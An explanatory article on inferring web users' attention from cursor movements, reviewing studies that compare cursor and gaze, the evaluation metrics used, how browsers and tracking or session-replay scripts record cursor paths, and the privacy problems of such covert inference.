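# Covert inference of attention from cursor movements, and its privacy and surveillance problems

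## What it means to infer attention from a cursor

A web page can record where a visitor moves the mouse cursor, and a statistical model can use that record to estimate whether the visitor noticed an advertisement, a search result or some other part of the page. Researchers have studied the link between cursor movements and gaze since about 2001, mostly because cursor tracking costs far less than eye tracking. Inferring people's attention without their knowledge raises a privacy problem, because what they look at or pass over on a page can reveal interests they never told anyone about.

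A person searches Google for "rolex watches", moves the mouse for about three seconds and clicks a result. The site's owner wants to know whether the person saw the block of advertising to the right of the results. Arapakis and Leiva (2020), in *Learning Efficient Representations of Mouse Movements to Predict User Attention*, collected 2,289 usable visits of this kind. They paid people 20 cents each to complete one shopping search on a copy of a Google results page with all but one advertisement removed. A script recorded the cursor's position every 150 milliseconds, or about 20 times per visit.

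The visit involves recording, inference and use, and treating them as one step causes a good deal of confusion. Recording produces a cursor trajectory, which is a time-ordered list of the cursor's screen positions. Inference turns the trajectory into a probability that the person noticed the advertisement; Arapakis and Leiva's models classify it as noticed when this probability exceeds 0.5. Use is whatever somebody does with that result, such as moving the advertisement or charging the advertiser for it. The experiment only compared the results with a questionnaire. A site can also record trajectories for years without inferring anything, but whoever holds the recordings can run a model on them later.

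### What counts as noticing

Noticing an element of a page means looking at it or registering it. This is hard to measure because an advertisement can be on the screen without anyone looking at it, and a person can look at it without reading it, or read it and forget it.

The advertising industry has long settled for measuring whether an ad was on the screen, which does not show where the visitor was looking. According to ANA's *Media Rating Council Updates Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2015), a display ad counts as viewable only if at least half of its pixels are in view for one continuous second, or two seconds for video. The rule comes from the Media Rating Council (MRC), an industry body that audits audience measurement. Its text, MRC's *Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guideline* (2015), specifies that timing starts once half the pixels are showing. A genuine click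 can make up for missing pixels or time, but a mouse-over alone generally cannot.

An eye tracker detects fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot, but researchers still have to decide how much looking counts as noticing. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results Pages*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) recorded 47 people over 2,776 visits and discarded fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds. They counted an advertisement as noticed when its share of a person's total fixation time exceeded an adjustable threshold. They set this threshold at the median, so at most half of the visits could count as noticing, whatever people actually saw. In *AdSight*, Villaizán-Vallelado, Salvatori and colleagues (2025) applied a different rule to the same recordings. They grouped neighbouring fixations within a slot (a place on the page that holds one advertisement)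 and required a group to exceed the median in both total time and number of fixations. The same eye movements could therefore count as noticing in one paper and not in the other.

Reading is a stricter standard than looking. Arapakis and Leiva cite a 2014 study by Yiqun Liu and colleagues in which people read only about half of the search results they fixated on, because they skim a page before settling on anything.

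The 2020 experiment measured memory. After the search, when the page was no longer visible, people answered a questionnaire about how much attention they had paid to the advertisement, on a five-point scale from "Not at all" to "Very much". The researchers discarded undecided answers and grouped the rest into yes and no. Someone who glanced at the advertisement and forgot it at once would be counted as not having noticed it, and someone might say they had noticed it just to please the questioner.

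### Scoring the guesses

A study's definition of attention determines its ground-truth labels, the answers researchers use to train and test a model. Suppose six people visit a page and four notice the advertisement. The model gives each person a score between 0 and 1 without access to the labels.

| Visitor | Noticed the ad? | Model's score | Model's answer at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
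| Ana | yes | 0.9 | noticed |
| Ben | yes | 0.8 | noticed |
| Chloe | yes | 0.4 | did not notice |
| Dev | yes | 0.3 | did not notice |
| Eva | no | 0.6 | noticed |
| Finn | no | 0.2 | did not notice |

Precision is the share of the model's "noticed" answers that are right. The model gave that answer for Ana, Ben and Eva, and two of the three did notice, so precision is 2/3. Recall is the share of the people who noticed that the model found: Ana and Ben out of four, or 1/2. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

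$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.57 here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", depends only on how the scores rank people, not on the cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who noticed and one who did not, in which the person who noticed has the higher score. There are eight such pairs here. Ana and Ben score higher than both Eva and Finn, and Chloe and Dev score higher than Finn only, so the AUC is six out of eight, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

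Both F1 and AUC are worth reporting, because a useless model can have a high F1. A model that gives all six visitors a score of 0.9 classifies every one of them as "noticed". Its precision is 4/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8, compared with 0.57 for the model in the table. Its AUC is 0.5, because it gives the same score to visitors who noticed and visitors who didn't.

For advertisements on the right of the page, Arapakis and Leiva's best model reached an AUC of 0.739, close to the toy example, and an F1 of 0.731. This F1 averages the scores for people who noticed the advertisement and people who did not, weighted by group size. Of the 640 people with a usable answer about the right-hand advertisement, 462 said they had noticed it, so answering "noticed" for everybody would score about 0.61. The model's improvement over that baseline is real but fairly modest. The model was also the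 best of 44 combinations of model and input format, and the median AUC for that position was 0.594.

A score also depends on the quality of the labels. Latifzadeh and colleagues trained the same kind of model on their own eye-tracking labels and on the questionnaire labels from the earlier experiment. For organic ads, text advertisements styled like search results, F1 was 0.93 with eye tracking and 0.56 with the questionnaire. For direct display ads, the separate blocks with pictures or prices, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. They conclude that self-reports are the noisier labels. That is probably right, but the labels may not account for the whole gap, because the two sets of recordings differ in other ways. The laboratory visits had a median length of 20 seconds, while the online recordings held about three seconds of cursor data from people paid 20 cents.

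### Why clicks and eye trackers fall short

Search engines have always counted clicks to learn what interests a visitor, but many searches end without one. *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), by the audience-research company SparkToro, reports that 68.01% of American Google searches ended without a click between January and April 2026, up from 60.45% in 2024, though the two figures come from different panels of users. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. After about two-thirds of their searches, they moved on within Google or left for another site without clicking a result, and after many of the rest they stopped browsing. They clicked an ordinary result link in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI-written summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one.

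Other counts are much lower. In iPullRank's *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior*, the monthly zero-click share peaks at 45.6%, in December 2025. The share evidently depends on whose browsing a company records and what it counts as a click. Even by the lowest of these counts, a search engine has no click to learn from in nearly half of all searches.

A search without a click may still have succeeded, because the visitor may have found the answer on the results page itself. Researchers call this good abandonment. *No Clicks, No Problem* (Huang, White and Dumais, 2011), a Microsoft study, gives the example of the query "lost finale explanation", which 22 people issued 25 times. Nobody clicked the fourth result or the advertisements on the right, but cursors had moved over both.

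In the 2025 laboratory recordings, participants were told to pick something to buy. When a page had a right-hand advertisement, they ended about 12% of visits by clicking it, but they noticed it in 46% of visits, according to the eye-tracking rule in *AdSight*. An advertiser who counted only clicks would miss most of the people who had seen the advertisement.

An eye tracker would close that gap, but only for a few people at a time. The laboratory study paid 47 volunteers 20 euros each to come in, and the researchers recalibrated the device before every block of ten pages. Huang and colleagues put a script of about 750 bytes into Bing's results page, so nobody had to install anything. In less than four weeks, they collected cursor data from 366,473 searches by Microsoft employees.

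Advertisers have their own reasons to infer attention. Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues point to pay-per-attention auctions, in which an advertiser pays only when the visitor notices the advertisement. According to EMARKETER's *Attention measurement inches toward credibility with new IAB and MRC standards*, advertisers are beginning to measure attention instead of viewability, and vendors use signals that include cursor placement, eye tracking, surveys and scrolling speed. Because vendors do not all use the same signals, they can reach different conclusions about the same campaign. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, and the Media Rating Council (MRC) have tried to standardize these measurements. Their *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) treat consistent measurement as a condition for advertisers to accept such metrics.

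Search engine companies want attention data to rank results and lay out pages, and researchers have a newer use for it. *Through Their Eyes* (2026) examines gaze and cursor dwell in 575 sessions of people choosing a film. It finds that attention before the click corresponds strongly to the choice, and proposes training simulated users to look where real ones look.

### What makes it covert

People know when they are being calibrated for an eye tracker, but a website can track a visitor's cursor without the visitor doing or noticing anything. Browsers ask permission before a page uses the camera or location, but not before it follows the cursor, and nothing on the screen changes while the tracking script runs. Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021) point out in *My Mouse, My Rules* that a private browsing window does not prevent this tracking and that users have no easy way to opt out. They suggest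 that browsers could ask for consent, much as phones do when an app requests access to something sensitive.

Covert inference is drawing a conclusion about a person from their behaviour without their knowledge. It can happen even when the person knows they are being recorded. Someone who has read in a privacy notice that a site logs mouse movements still does not know that the site has concluded they noticed the watches, although they never said so. Because they cannot see this conclusion, they cannot dispute it, and with an AUC of 0.74, a fair number of such conclusions will be wrong.

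The people in the 2020 experiment were better off than an ordinary visitor in this respect. Leiva and colleagues, who reused recordings from the same project, report that participants agreed to share their browsing data. But participants did not learn that the researchers were interested in advertisements until the questionnaire. Arapakis and Leiva let each person take part only once, because the question would have alerted them to the advertisement and could have changed how they behaved on a second page. A commercial site that also wants natural behaviour has some reason not to disclose what it is measuring.

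Concern about the privacy of cursor tracking came late. In a 2001 conference paper, Mon Chu Chen, John Anderson and Myeong Ho Sohn compared 100 eye and cursor positions from five people browsing the web, and found that the eye and the cursor were closer together in the parts of a page that people attended to. Early tracking systems logged only clicks, which show a person's final choice but little of what led up to it, so researchers began to add movements, hovers and scrolling. Laboratory studies of a few dozen people followed, and in 2011 Huang and colleagues published a study on a working search engine. For years afterwards, researchers made predictions from features of the movement that they designed by hand, 638 of them in one earlier study by Arapakis and Leiva. In 2020 the same pair trained neural networks on raw trajectories instead. A year later they and Costas Iordanou published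 *My Mouse, My Rules*, which showed that a few lines of code could also be used to guess a visitor's age and gender, and warned of "massive tracking campaigns" by companies offering ordinary website analytics.

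## How a web page records the cursor

A mouse typically reports its movement to the computer 100 times a second, and some models do so 2,000 times. The operating system moves the cursor and passes each new position to the browser. The browser then creates a mousemove event, a message containing the cursor's position for the page's scripts, and puts it in a queue with the page's other tasks. Any script registered for these events receives them in turn.

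Most screens redraw only 60 times a second, so a page gains nothing visible from 100 updates a second. Since version 60, Google's Chrome browser has held mousemove events until just before it draws the next frame and merged those that piled up, as Tapuska explains in *Aligned input events*. A developer quoted in a Mozilla bug report counted one mousemove event per frame in Chrome, but about two in Firefox and about four in Safari. W3C's *Pointer Events* (2026), the web standard for mouse, pen and touch input, allows browsers to delay and merge movement events however they choose.

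A script can still recover the cursor's full path after the browser merges events. Chrome added a function that returns every position combined in a merged event, mainly so that drawing programs could produce smooth curves. The standard's privacy section acknowledges that a malicious script can record the exact path of a mouse, which people typically consider confidential. It suggests that browsers could let users switch off sensor readings such as a pen's pressure and tilt, but that would not affect cursor positions.

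### Listening and polling

A script can listen, storing every event as the browser delivers it, or poll, storing events only at fixed intervals and skipping those in between.

Arapakis and Leiva used evtrack, a free JavaScript library that Leiva wrote. A site owner adds one file to the page and enters the address of the server that will store the logs. According to the library's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *evtrack*, the script listens by default to every type of event, including key presses, copying and pasting. It sends the collected data to the server every 30 seconds. The 2020 experiment polled mousemove events every 150 milliseconds and listened for everything else, such as clicks and scrolling. Latifzadeh and colleagues used the same library for their laboratory recordings.

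Each event becomes one line of a text file, with the time in milliseconds, the cursor's x and y coordinates, the type of event and the page element under the cursor. The server also receives a second file describing the visit. In the example from the instructions, this file holds an IP address, the date, the page's address, the browser version and the sizes of the screen and window.

Leiva and Huang, in *Building a Better Mousetrap*, give a short log from a similar script that listens instead of polling. Here it is with the times counted from the first line and the elements in plain words:

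| Time (ms) | x | y | Event | Element under the cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 343 | 248 | mousemove | a block inside the first section |
| 8 | 350 | 262 | mousemove | the main content area |
| 16 | 355 | 269 | mousemove | the main content area |
| 24 | 359 | 282 | mousemove | the second section |
| 32 | 365 | 298 | mousemove | the second section |
| 63 | 365 | 298 | mousedown | the second section |

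The cursor moves about 55 pixels in 32 milliseconds and stops, and the visitor presses the button 31 milliseconds later. A script polling every 150 milliseconds would have stored at most one of the five movements. A cursor moving at the same speed would travel more than 250 pixels between samples, so it could cross a small advertisement without the script recording any position inside it.

Researchers accept this loss to reduce the amount of data they collect. The script used in the Microsoft study of Bing, published in 2011, instead stored a position only when the cursor had paused for more than 40 milliseconds, which still closely approximated its path. Leiva and Huang report that, among commercial services, MouseFlow polled every 100 milliseconds, while ClickTale captured every event and sent the data in one-kilobyte batches.

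### How much data a visit leaves

The 2,289 visits in the 2020 experiment hold 45,082 cursor positions, or 19.7 per visit. The lines in the log above take up between 53 and 64 bytes each in their original form, so 60 bytes is a fair estimate for one position:

$$19.7 \times 60 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.2 \text{ kilobytes per visit}$$

A million visits would then need about 1.2 gigabytes for the positions alone. Clicks, scrolling, element attributes and the file describing the visit could double or triple the total, but it would still fit on an ordinary memory stick.

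Recording every movement takes more space. Leiva and Huang recorded 10,471 visits to a public website about award-winning computer science papers without sampling. The median recording was 8.0 kilobytes and the mean 19.7, so a million such visits would fill about 20 gigabytes. They warn that a minute of interaction can produce nearly a megabyte, but the average on their own site works out to about 13 kilobytes a minute, presumably because people leave the mouse still for much of a visit.

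The main worry was the visitor's connection, since the browser has to upload the cursor data while the person is using the page. Storing the data costs so little by comparison that a site owner has little reason to delete old trajectories.

### Irregular times and different screens

A page that polls the cursor every 150 milliseconds can record positions further apart than that, because the browser queues events and may deliver them late when the page is busy loading or running other scripts. A still cursor produces no mousemove events, so the three seconds of cursor data in an average visit cover only the time the cursor was moving, and the visit may have lasted longer.

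Some visits leave no trajectory because the visitor never moves the mouse. This happened with 176 of the 3,085 people who finished the study behind *The Attentive Cursor Dataset* (Leiva and Arapakis, 2020), which describes the public release of the project's recordings.

The gaps between positions can be informative. Leiva and Arapakis cite several earlier studies in which a motionless cursor meant that the person was taking in information. But the timestamps show only how long a gap lasted, and a two-second gap could also mean that the cursor had left the window or that the person had looked away from the screen.

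Positions also need adjusting before anyone can compare visitors. A horizontal position of 1,200 pixels is close to the right edge of a window 1,280 pixels wide, but not far past the middle of one 1,920 pixels wide. Arapakis and Leiva divided each horizontal position by the width of the viewport, the part of the browser window that shows the page. A cursor at 960 pixels in the narrower window and one at 1,440 in the wider both become 0.75. They left vertical positions unchanged, citing the results page's fixed-width layout.

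The same fixed layout makes the horizontal adjustment questionable. If the page's columns start at the left edge of the window, an advertisement 700 pixels from that edge gets the value 0.55 in the narrower window and 0.36 in the wider one. The model's input would put the same advertisement in two places. Logging the page element avoids this problem, because it identifies what was under the cursor at any window size. Latifzadeh and colleagues also avoided it, by showing every page full-screen on a 1,280 by 1,024 pixel monitor.

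### Scripts from the site and from other companies

A site can run its own tracking script or one from another company, such as an analytics supplier. If the site puts the supplier's script directly into the page, the browser gives it the same access as the site's own code. Either script can follow the cursor across the whole page and read both the page's text and what visitors type into forms.

Many advertisements have less access because they sit in a frame, a separate page embedded in the main one. When the frame comes from a different domain, its scripts receive mousemove events only while the cursor is inside the frame. They can detect that the cursor entered the advertisement, but not that it approached and turned away. To get the full trajectory, the advertiser needs the site's cooperation or a script in the main page.

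The site and its supplier can also each combine a trajectory with different information. A shop can match it to a customer's account and past orders. A supplier may know less about the customer, but its script can run on thousands of sites. Leiva and colleagues describe how an outside company can recognise the same visitor across sites by using a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. A supplier could use such cookies to join trajectories from different sites, unless the browser blocks them.

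Tracking scripts once had to send cursor recordings to another company indirectly, because browsers restricted the data that scripts could exchange with other domains. Pages could still load images from anywhere, so the scripts requested an image and wrote the cursor data into its address, as Leiva and Huang explain. Newer browsers allow direct uploads if the receiving server permits them.

### Replaying a visit

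Session replay lets a site owner watch a visit after it has happened, and has led to lawsuits in the United States. A typical recorder saves the structure of the page when the visitor arrives, then logs each later change along with the cursor positions, clicks, scrolling and typing. The player rebuilds the page in the owner's browser and moves a drawn cursor through the stored positions at the stored times. *Interactive Hypervideo Visualization for Browsing Behavior Analysis* compares the result to video, though the software does not normally film the screen.

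Tealeaf, a replay product from Acoustic, stops recording mouse movements after 1,000 positions in each screen view, according to its documentation, *Track mouse movements*. At one position every 150 milliseconds, it would reach that limit after two and a half minutes of continuous movement.

The log contains only some of the cursor's positions, so replay software has to fill in the path between them. Arapakis and Leiva drew straight lines between positions when they turned trajectories into pictures. A replay that does the same can show the cursor crossing an advertisement it actually went around.

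Replay also captures much more than the cursor. The supplier Mouseflow demonstrates its product on a page that records its visitors. According to Mouseflow's *What does the demo record?*, the software records all activity except passwords, credit card details, form fields with more than three digits in a row and any fields that the site owner excludes. Going by that list, it would record a description of a medical problem typed into a comment box unless the owner had excluded the box.

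### Private browsing and pages without JavaScript

Private browsing does not stop cursor tracking, as Leiva and colleagues noted. It mainly limits what the browser keeps on the visitor's device, deleting data such as history and cookies when the session ends. The page's scripts still run and receive mousemove events, although the lack of old cookies makes it harder to connect the visit to earlier ones.

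A page can also track the cursor with JavaScript switched off, as Leiva and colleagues state, but only much more crudely. Browsers deliver mousemove events to scripts, so a page without scripts cannot log a trajectory. It can still use its style sheet, the code that sets colours and layout, to show a new background picture when the cursor enters an element. If the browser has to fetch that picture from a server, the request shows when the cursor reached the element.

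This method does not give the cursor's exact position, its speed or the moment it left. The browser also tends to cache the picture, so a second pass over the same element may produce no request. A site could cover the page with a grid of small areas, each with its own picture, and get a rough path from the order of the requests. This path would be a poor substitute for the recordings in the 2020 experiment, but a single request could show that the cursor had touched an advertisement.

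Leiva and colleagues cite only one paper for their statement about JavaScript, *Protecting Browsers from Cross-origin CSS Attacks*, by Lin-Shung Huang and colleagues (2010). It describes how an attacker can use style sheets to steal data from another site, which is a different problem from cursor tracking.

### Trackpads, touchscreens and keyboards

A laptop's touchpad moves the same cursor as a mouse. According to the W3C, browsers and operating systems generally treat the two as a single device, so a script cannot tell them apart by event type. Leiva and Arapakis told participants to use a mouse, not a touchpad, but the event types in their logs do not show whether everyone did.

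A touchscreen has no cursor to follow between taps. Because many older pages were built for a mouse, the browser usually creates a mousemove event just before it reports a tap, so a log from a phone can contain mousemove entries even though nothing moved towards the target. When someone scrolls by dragging a finger, the browser takes over the gesture and stops sending movement events to the page.

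Phones still supply taps, scrolling and zooming, which show what part of a page was on the screen and for how long. Leiva and colleagues suggest using scrolling and zoom gestures to profile people on phones, but do not expect their mouse-based method to work there unchanged. Acoustic tracks movement only for mouse cursors, and not on mobile devices. A pen falls between a mouse and a finger, since some screens detect it hovering above the surface and can also report its pressure and tilt.

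People who navigate with a keyboard can activate links without moving a cursor. The standard requires browsers to mark the resulting clicks as not coming from a pointing device. W3C warns that information about how a person operates a page could let a malicious site infer that they use assistive technology.

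## How closely the cursor follows the eye

Cursor movements can reveal attention only if people's hands and eyes move together. They often do, because people look at a link before they click it. *SearchGazer*, by Papoutsaki, Laskey and Huang, uses this habit to turn an ordinary webcam into an eye tracker. As people use a search page, the software learns from their clicks which image of the eyes goes with which position on the screen.

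Some people also use the cursor to help them read. Rodden, Fu and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Mouse Coordination Patterns on Web Search Results Pages*, recorded 32 people using Google and discarded the data from seven because of problems calibrating the eye tracker. They sorted 175 visits by hand, all from tasks with no single right result. In 56 visits, the person moved the cursor down the page roughly level with the text they were reading. In 18, the person ran it along a line of text. One person traced the sentence naming Katharine Hepburn as the winner of the most Academy Awards for Best Actress, then ended the task without clicking.

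In 28 visits, people left the cursor on the most promising result so far while they read on. One man rested it on the title of the third result while he read the fourth and fifth. He then moved it just below the fifth while he rechecked the first and second, and clicked the fifth. The cursor was not where he was looking for most of that visit, but it stopped at the result he had marked as promising and at the one he chose.

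In the other 97 visits, more than half of the total, people moved the mouse only to click or to operate the browser. That share would probably be higher in everyday searching, because Rodden and colleagues picked tasks that made people compare results. When a good result was near the top, people mostly just clicked it.

### Parking, scrolling and skimming

People often leave the mouse still while they read, sometimes in an empty part of the page. In *Measurement and Modeling of Eye-mouse Behavior*, Navalpakkam, Jentzsch and colleagues (2013) studied Google pages with and without a panel of facts and pictures on the right. Without the panel, people looked at the blank space it would have filled less than 1% of the time, but the cursor was there 9% of the time. Inferring attention from cursor position alone would overstate how much people looked at that space.

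Scrolling causes a different problem because it slides the page under a still cursor, changing the element beneath it although nobody has pointed at anything. In *Similarities and Differences Between Eye and Mouse Dynamics During Web Pages Exploration* (2021), Milisavljevic, Abate and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people who scroll fast look at the opposite part of the screen. In their newer recordings of 151 people on 18 French web pages, eye and mouse movements followed similar patterns over the course of a visit, while scrolling followed the reverse pattern.

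The cursor also lags behind the eye when a page opens. *User See, User Point* (Huang, White and Buscher, 2012) measured the average distance between gaze and cursor for each tenth of a second after a results page loaded. The distance peaked at 241 pixels after 600 milliseconds, when people had probably begun to skim the page without touching the mouse. It began to shrink after about two seconds.

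### From five people to 38

The 2001 study by Chen, Anderson and Sohn sorted cursor movements by whether the cursor stayed in one region of the page or moved to another. Lagun and Agichtein report in *Inferring Searcher Attention by Jointly Modeling User Interactions and Content Salience* that the cursor was closest to the gaze when people moved it to point or click, and was a poorer guide when idle. The 2001 study had only five participants, too few to establish a typical distance between cursor and gaze, but larger studies have since found the same pattern.

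Qi Guo and Eugene Agichtein (2010) recorded ten people doing 20 searches each. They studied when the cursor is a reliable guide to where someone is looking, rather than how far apart eye and cursor are on average. Their model used cursor behaviour to judge whether the eye was within a set radius of the cursor, between 100 and 200 pixels, and identified close alignment with 77% accuracy. A site could in principle use such a model to ignore cursor data when the user was probably looking elsewhere.

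Later work took its benchmark for the distance between gaze and cursor from the 2011 Microsoft study *No Clicks, No Problem*. Huang and colleagues analysed laboratory recordings of 38 people who each did 32 searches, half of them for a particular page and half for a fact. The mean distance between the point of gaze and the cursor was 178 pixels, about ten lines of text on that screen, and the median was 143 pixels. The cursor was most often just below the point of gaze.

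The horizontal distance between cursor and gaze was larger than the vertical distance, as Guo and Agichtein had also found. One reason may be that people keep the cursor to the side so that it doesn't cover what they are reading. Cursor position indicated gaze less accurately on the pages people reached from the search results, where the mean distance rose to 215 pixels.

The 2012 study returned to the same recordings, leaving out two people with incomplete data, and divided them by what the cursor was doing:

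| Cursor behaviour | Rule for recognising it | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Still for at least one second | 58.8% | 233 pixels |
| Examining | Any movement not covered by the other rules | 32.9% | 167 pixels |
| Reading | At least 150 pixels to the right and 50 back, within a band 50 pixels high | 2.5% | 150 pixels |
| Action | The second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels |
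| Click | The click itself | none | 74 pixels |

The cursor is a good guide to gaze just before a click, but that is when it is least useful to a site, because the click already shows what the person chose. The cursor was still well over half the time, and the eye was then usually far from it.

People also differed a great deal. Some kept the cursor within about 130 pixels of their gaze on average, while others averaged about 280. One woman left the cursor inactive 29% of the time, another 79%. Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender and attributed the differences to personal habit. The search task mattered less than the person. Website operators have no eye tracker to measure a new visitor's habits, so they can't easily tell whose cursor closely follows their gaze.

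### The hand arrives late

To find out whether the cursor trails the eye, the 2012 study shifted the cursor record against the gaze record in steps of 50 milliseconds and calculated the error at each step. If $g(t)$ is the position of the gaze at time $t$ and $c(t)$ that of the cursor, the error for a delay $\tau$ is

$$E(\tau) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g(t_i) - c(t_i + \tau) \rVert^2}$$

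where $n$ is the number of moments compared. The average error was smallest at a delay of 700 milliseconds. In other words, people looked somewhere and the cursor got there about two-thirds of a second later, if it went there at all. The best delay ranged from 250 milliseconds to more than a second, and nobody led with the cursor.

Even with the best correction for the delay, the error was still 229 pixels. Huang and colleagues did better with a linear model that also used the time since the page loaded, the time since the last movement and the cursor's later positions. On people it had not been trained on, the model reduced the error from 236.6 pixels to 181.1. Some of that gain may come from the model's tendency to place its estimates near the middle of the screen, where they are never very far wrong. Time since loading was also more useful than the cursor's position for estimating horizontal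 gaze.

On commercial heatmaps, which colour a page by where cursors have been, the paper states that "claiming that the cursor approximates the gaze is misguided".

### Poor positions, good totals

In a 2013 Google study, Navalpakkam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single positions but found that cursor and eye agreed much more closely in totals. They gave 31 people 24 search tasks and excluded five participants because of calibration problems. The right-hand panel appeared in half of the tasks. It held the answer to some, such as naming Julia Roberts's children, but not to others, such as finding out what *People* magazine had written about her.

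The researchers divided the page into six areas, such as the top three results and the panel, and compared eye and mouse on several measures. They report r², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

| What they compared | r² between eye and mouse |
|---|---|
| Position at a given moment | below 0.05 |
| Time until first reaching an area | 0.33 |
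| Furthest point reached down the page | 0.44 |
| Number of visits to an area | 0.83 |
| Last area visited before a click or leaving | 0.86 |
| Share of the visit spent in an area | 0.89 |

The 0.89 correlation is easy to overrate, because people look mostly at the top results and keep the cursor there too. With the panel present, those results took over 60% of the time by either measure, and the bottom results less than 5%. This alone would make eye and cursor times correlate fairly well across areas, even if the cursor revealed nothing about how one visit differed from another.

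Changing the panel's relevance is a better test, because the panel stays in the same place. People looked at the panel 18% of the time when it held the answer and 8% when it did not. The cursor was on it 17% and 12% of the time, respectively. The cursor data therefore reflected what people found useful, but showed only about half the difference seen in gaze.

Navalpakkam and colleagues tried to predict which of 11 page elements a person was looking at. Their best model for general use was wrong 60.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a baseline that assumed people look exactly where they point. Counting a neighbouring element as correct reduced the model's error to 33.1%, which may be good enough for studying a layout but not for deciding whether somebody saw an advertisement next to a search result.

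Some tasks give people no reason to move the mouse. In *Mouse Movement During Relevance Judging*, Smucker, Guo and Toulis (2014) studied people who read web documents and judged their relevance to a search. According to Latifzadeh and colleagues, the study found that mouse movements did not indicate attention in simple tasks like this. That fits the other findings, since readers who only have to give a verdict have little to point at beforehand. Results from search pages, where people are looking for something to click, may therefore not carry over to a news article.

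### The 2025 recordings

These older studies were small by current standards, and most of their data never became public. Latifzadeh and colleagues released their data as AdSERP. They recruited 47 volunteers aged 19 to 44 through mailing lists and flyers at the University of Luxembourg. Each volunteer worked through six blocks of ten saved Google results pages, and no two people saw the same page.

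For each page, the volunteer first read a product's name and a ready-made query, "buy" followed by the product's title. They then had up to a minute to look at the results and click what they would choose. The software asked them to confirm the choice, and anyone who didn't could look for up to another minute. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 150 times a second. The researchers removed 44 visits with damaged log files, which left 2,776.

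Eye and cursor were about twice as far apart as in the Bing recordings:

| | Bing recordings (2011) | AdSERP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 47 |
| Task | Find a page or a fact | Choose a product |
| Mean distance | 178 pixels | 373 pixels |
| Standard deviation | 139 pixels | 294 pixels |
| Median distance | 143 pixels | 330 pixels |
| Direction of the larger gap | Horizontal | Vertical |

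Two random points on a screen of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels would be about 600 pixels apart on average, so 373 pixels is better than chance. It is hard to say how much better, because the eyes and the cursor both tend to stay near the column of results and would often be fairly close even if there were no link between them.

Latifzadeh and colleagues also compared gaze and cursor heatmaps using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one map reduces uncertainty about the other. The scores were between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the kinds of advertisement on the page, and zero would mean no reduction at all. These scores may exaggerate the mismatch, because a single visit leaves most of the page empty on both maps, so they have little information to share. The maps differed most, by another measure, on pages whose only advertisements were text.

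### Why the distance doubled

Screen size is not the reason, because both laboratories used 17-inch monitors with the same resolution. Age is also unlikely to be the reason. The Luxembourg volunteers were younger (mean age 30, against 45), but age made no significant difference in the Bing recordings.

How the studies counted time could explain part of the gap. The 2011 study measured the distance once for each logged cursor position, and its software logged positions only when the cursor moved. A cursor parked for ten seconds therefore added almost nothing to the average, although parked cursors are the furthest from the gaze. Latifzadeh and colleagues do not state how they paired the two signals. If they compared the cursor with every gaze sample, parked time would count in full. But even the inactive cursors in the Bing recordings were a median of only 233 pixels from the gaze, well short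 of 330.

A more mundane candidate is a mismatch in coordinates. Edmonds (2026), in *AllSERP*, reanalysed the dataset and found that the eye tracker and the cursor script had used different scales. The eye tracker measured positions on a page 1,280 pixels wide, while the script measured them on one 1,403 pixels wide. Without a correction, the cursor appears nearly 10% too far from the top left corner of the page. A cursor recorded 1,500 pixels down the page was really at

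$$1{,}500 \times \frac{1{,}280}{1{,}403} \approx 1{,}368 \text{ pixels},$$

an error of 132 pixels. The error grows towards the bottom of the page. Because results pages are much taller than they are wide, it is mostly vertical, which could explain why the vertical gap was the larger one in 2025 and the smaller one before.

The mistake was big enough to assign some clicks to the wrong element. In the uncorrected data, 29 clicks appeared to land on Google's "People also ask" boxes. After the correction, 26 of them were on the search result directly above. Edmonds also measured the distance from each final click to the nearest fixation in the preceding 1.5 seconds. The correction reduced the median distance from 128.8 pixels to 75.7.

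Edmonds did not recalculate the 373 pixels, and it isn't certain that the original figure used uncorrected positions. Even if it did, the error probably accounts for only part of the difference. For the error alone to add 195 pixels to the average, cursors would typically have to be more than 2,000 pixels down the page, about two full screens. That seems too far, because people clicked the first ordinary result more than any other.

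The measured distance also depends on timing. At the moment of the click, rather than in the run-up to it, Edmonds found a median distance of 468 pixels between cursor and gaze, compared with 74 in the Bing recordings. Edmonds does not identify the cause. People may already have been looking elsewhere, since Rodden and colleagues noticed that searchers often go on scanning the results after a click while they wait for the next page. The clocks of the eye tracker and the browser may also have been slightly out of sync, which would matter a lot because the eye moves several times a second.

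The remaining difference may reflect a real change in how people search. The Bing recordings come from pages with a plain column of text and from tasks that often had one right answer. The AdSERP pages had rows of product pictures, and their results were between 80 and 320 pixels tall. A shopper comparing products on such a page has more to look at and more reason to scroll without moving the cursor. The AdSERP volunteers took part between December 2022 and March 2023, before Google introduced AI-written summaries, so 373 pixels, or any corrected figure, may no longer hold.

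### What a path can hold that a position cannot

On these same recordings, a model reached an F1 score of 0.73 for display advertisements, even though the median distance between cursor and gaze was a third of the screen's height. The coordinate error probably affected the model's score less than the measured distance, because it stretched every trajectory in much the same way and a model can learn to correct for that.

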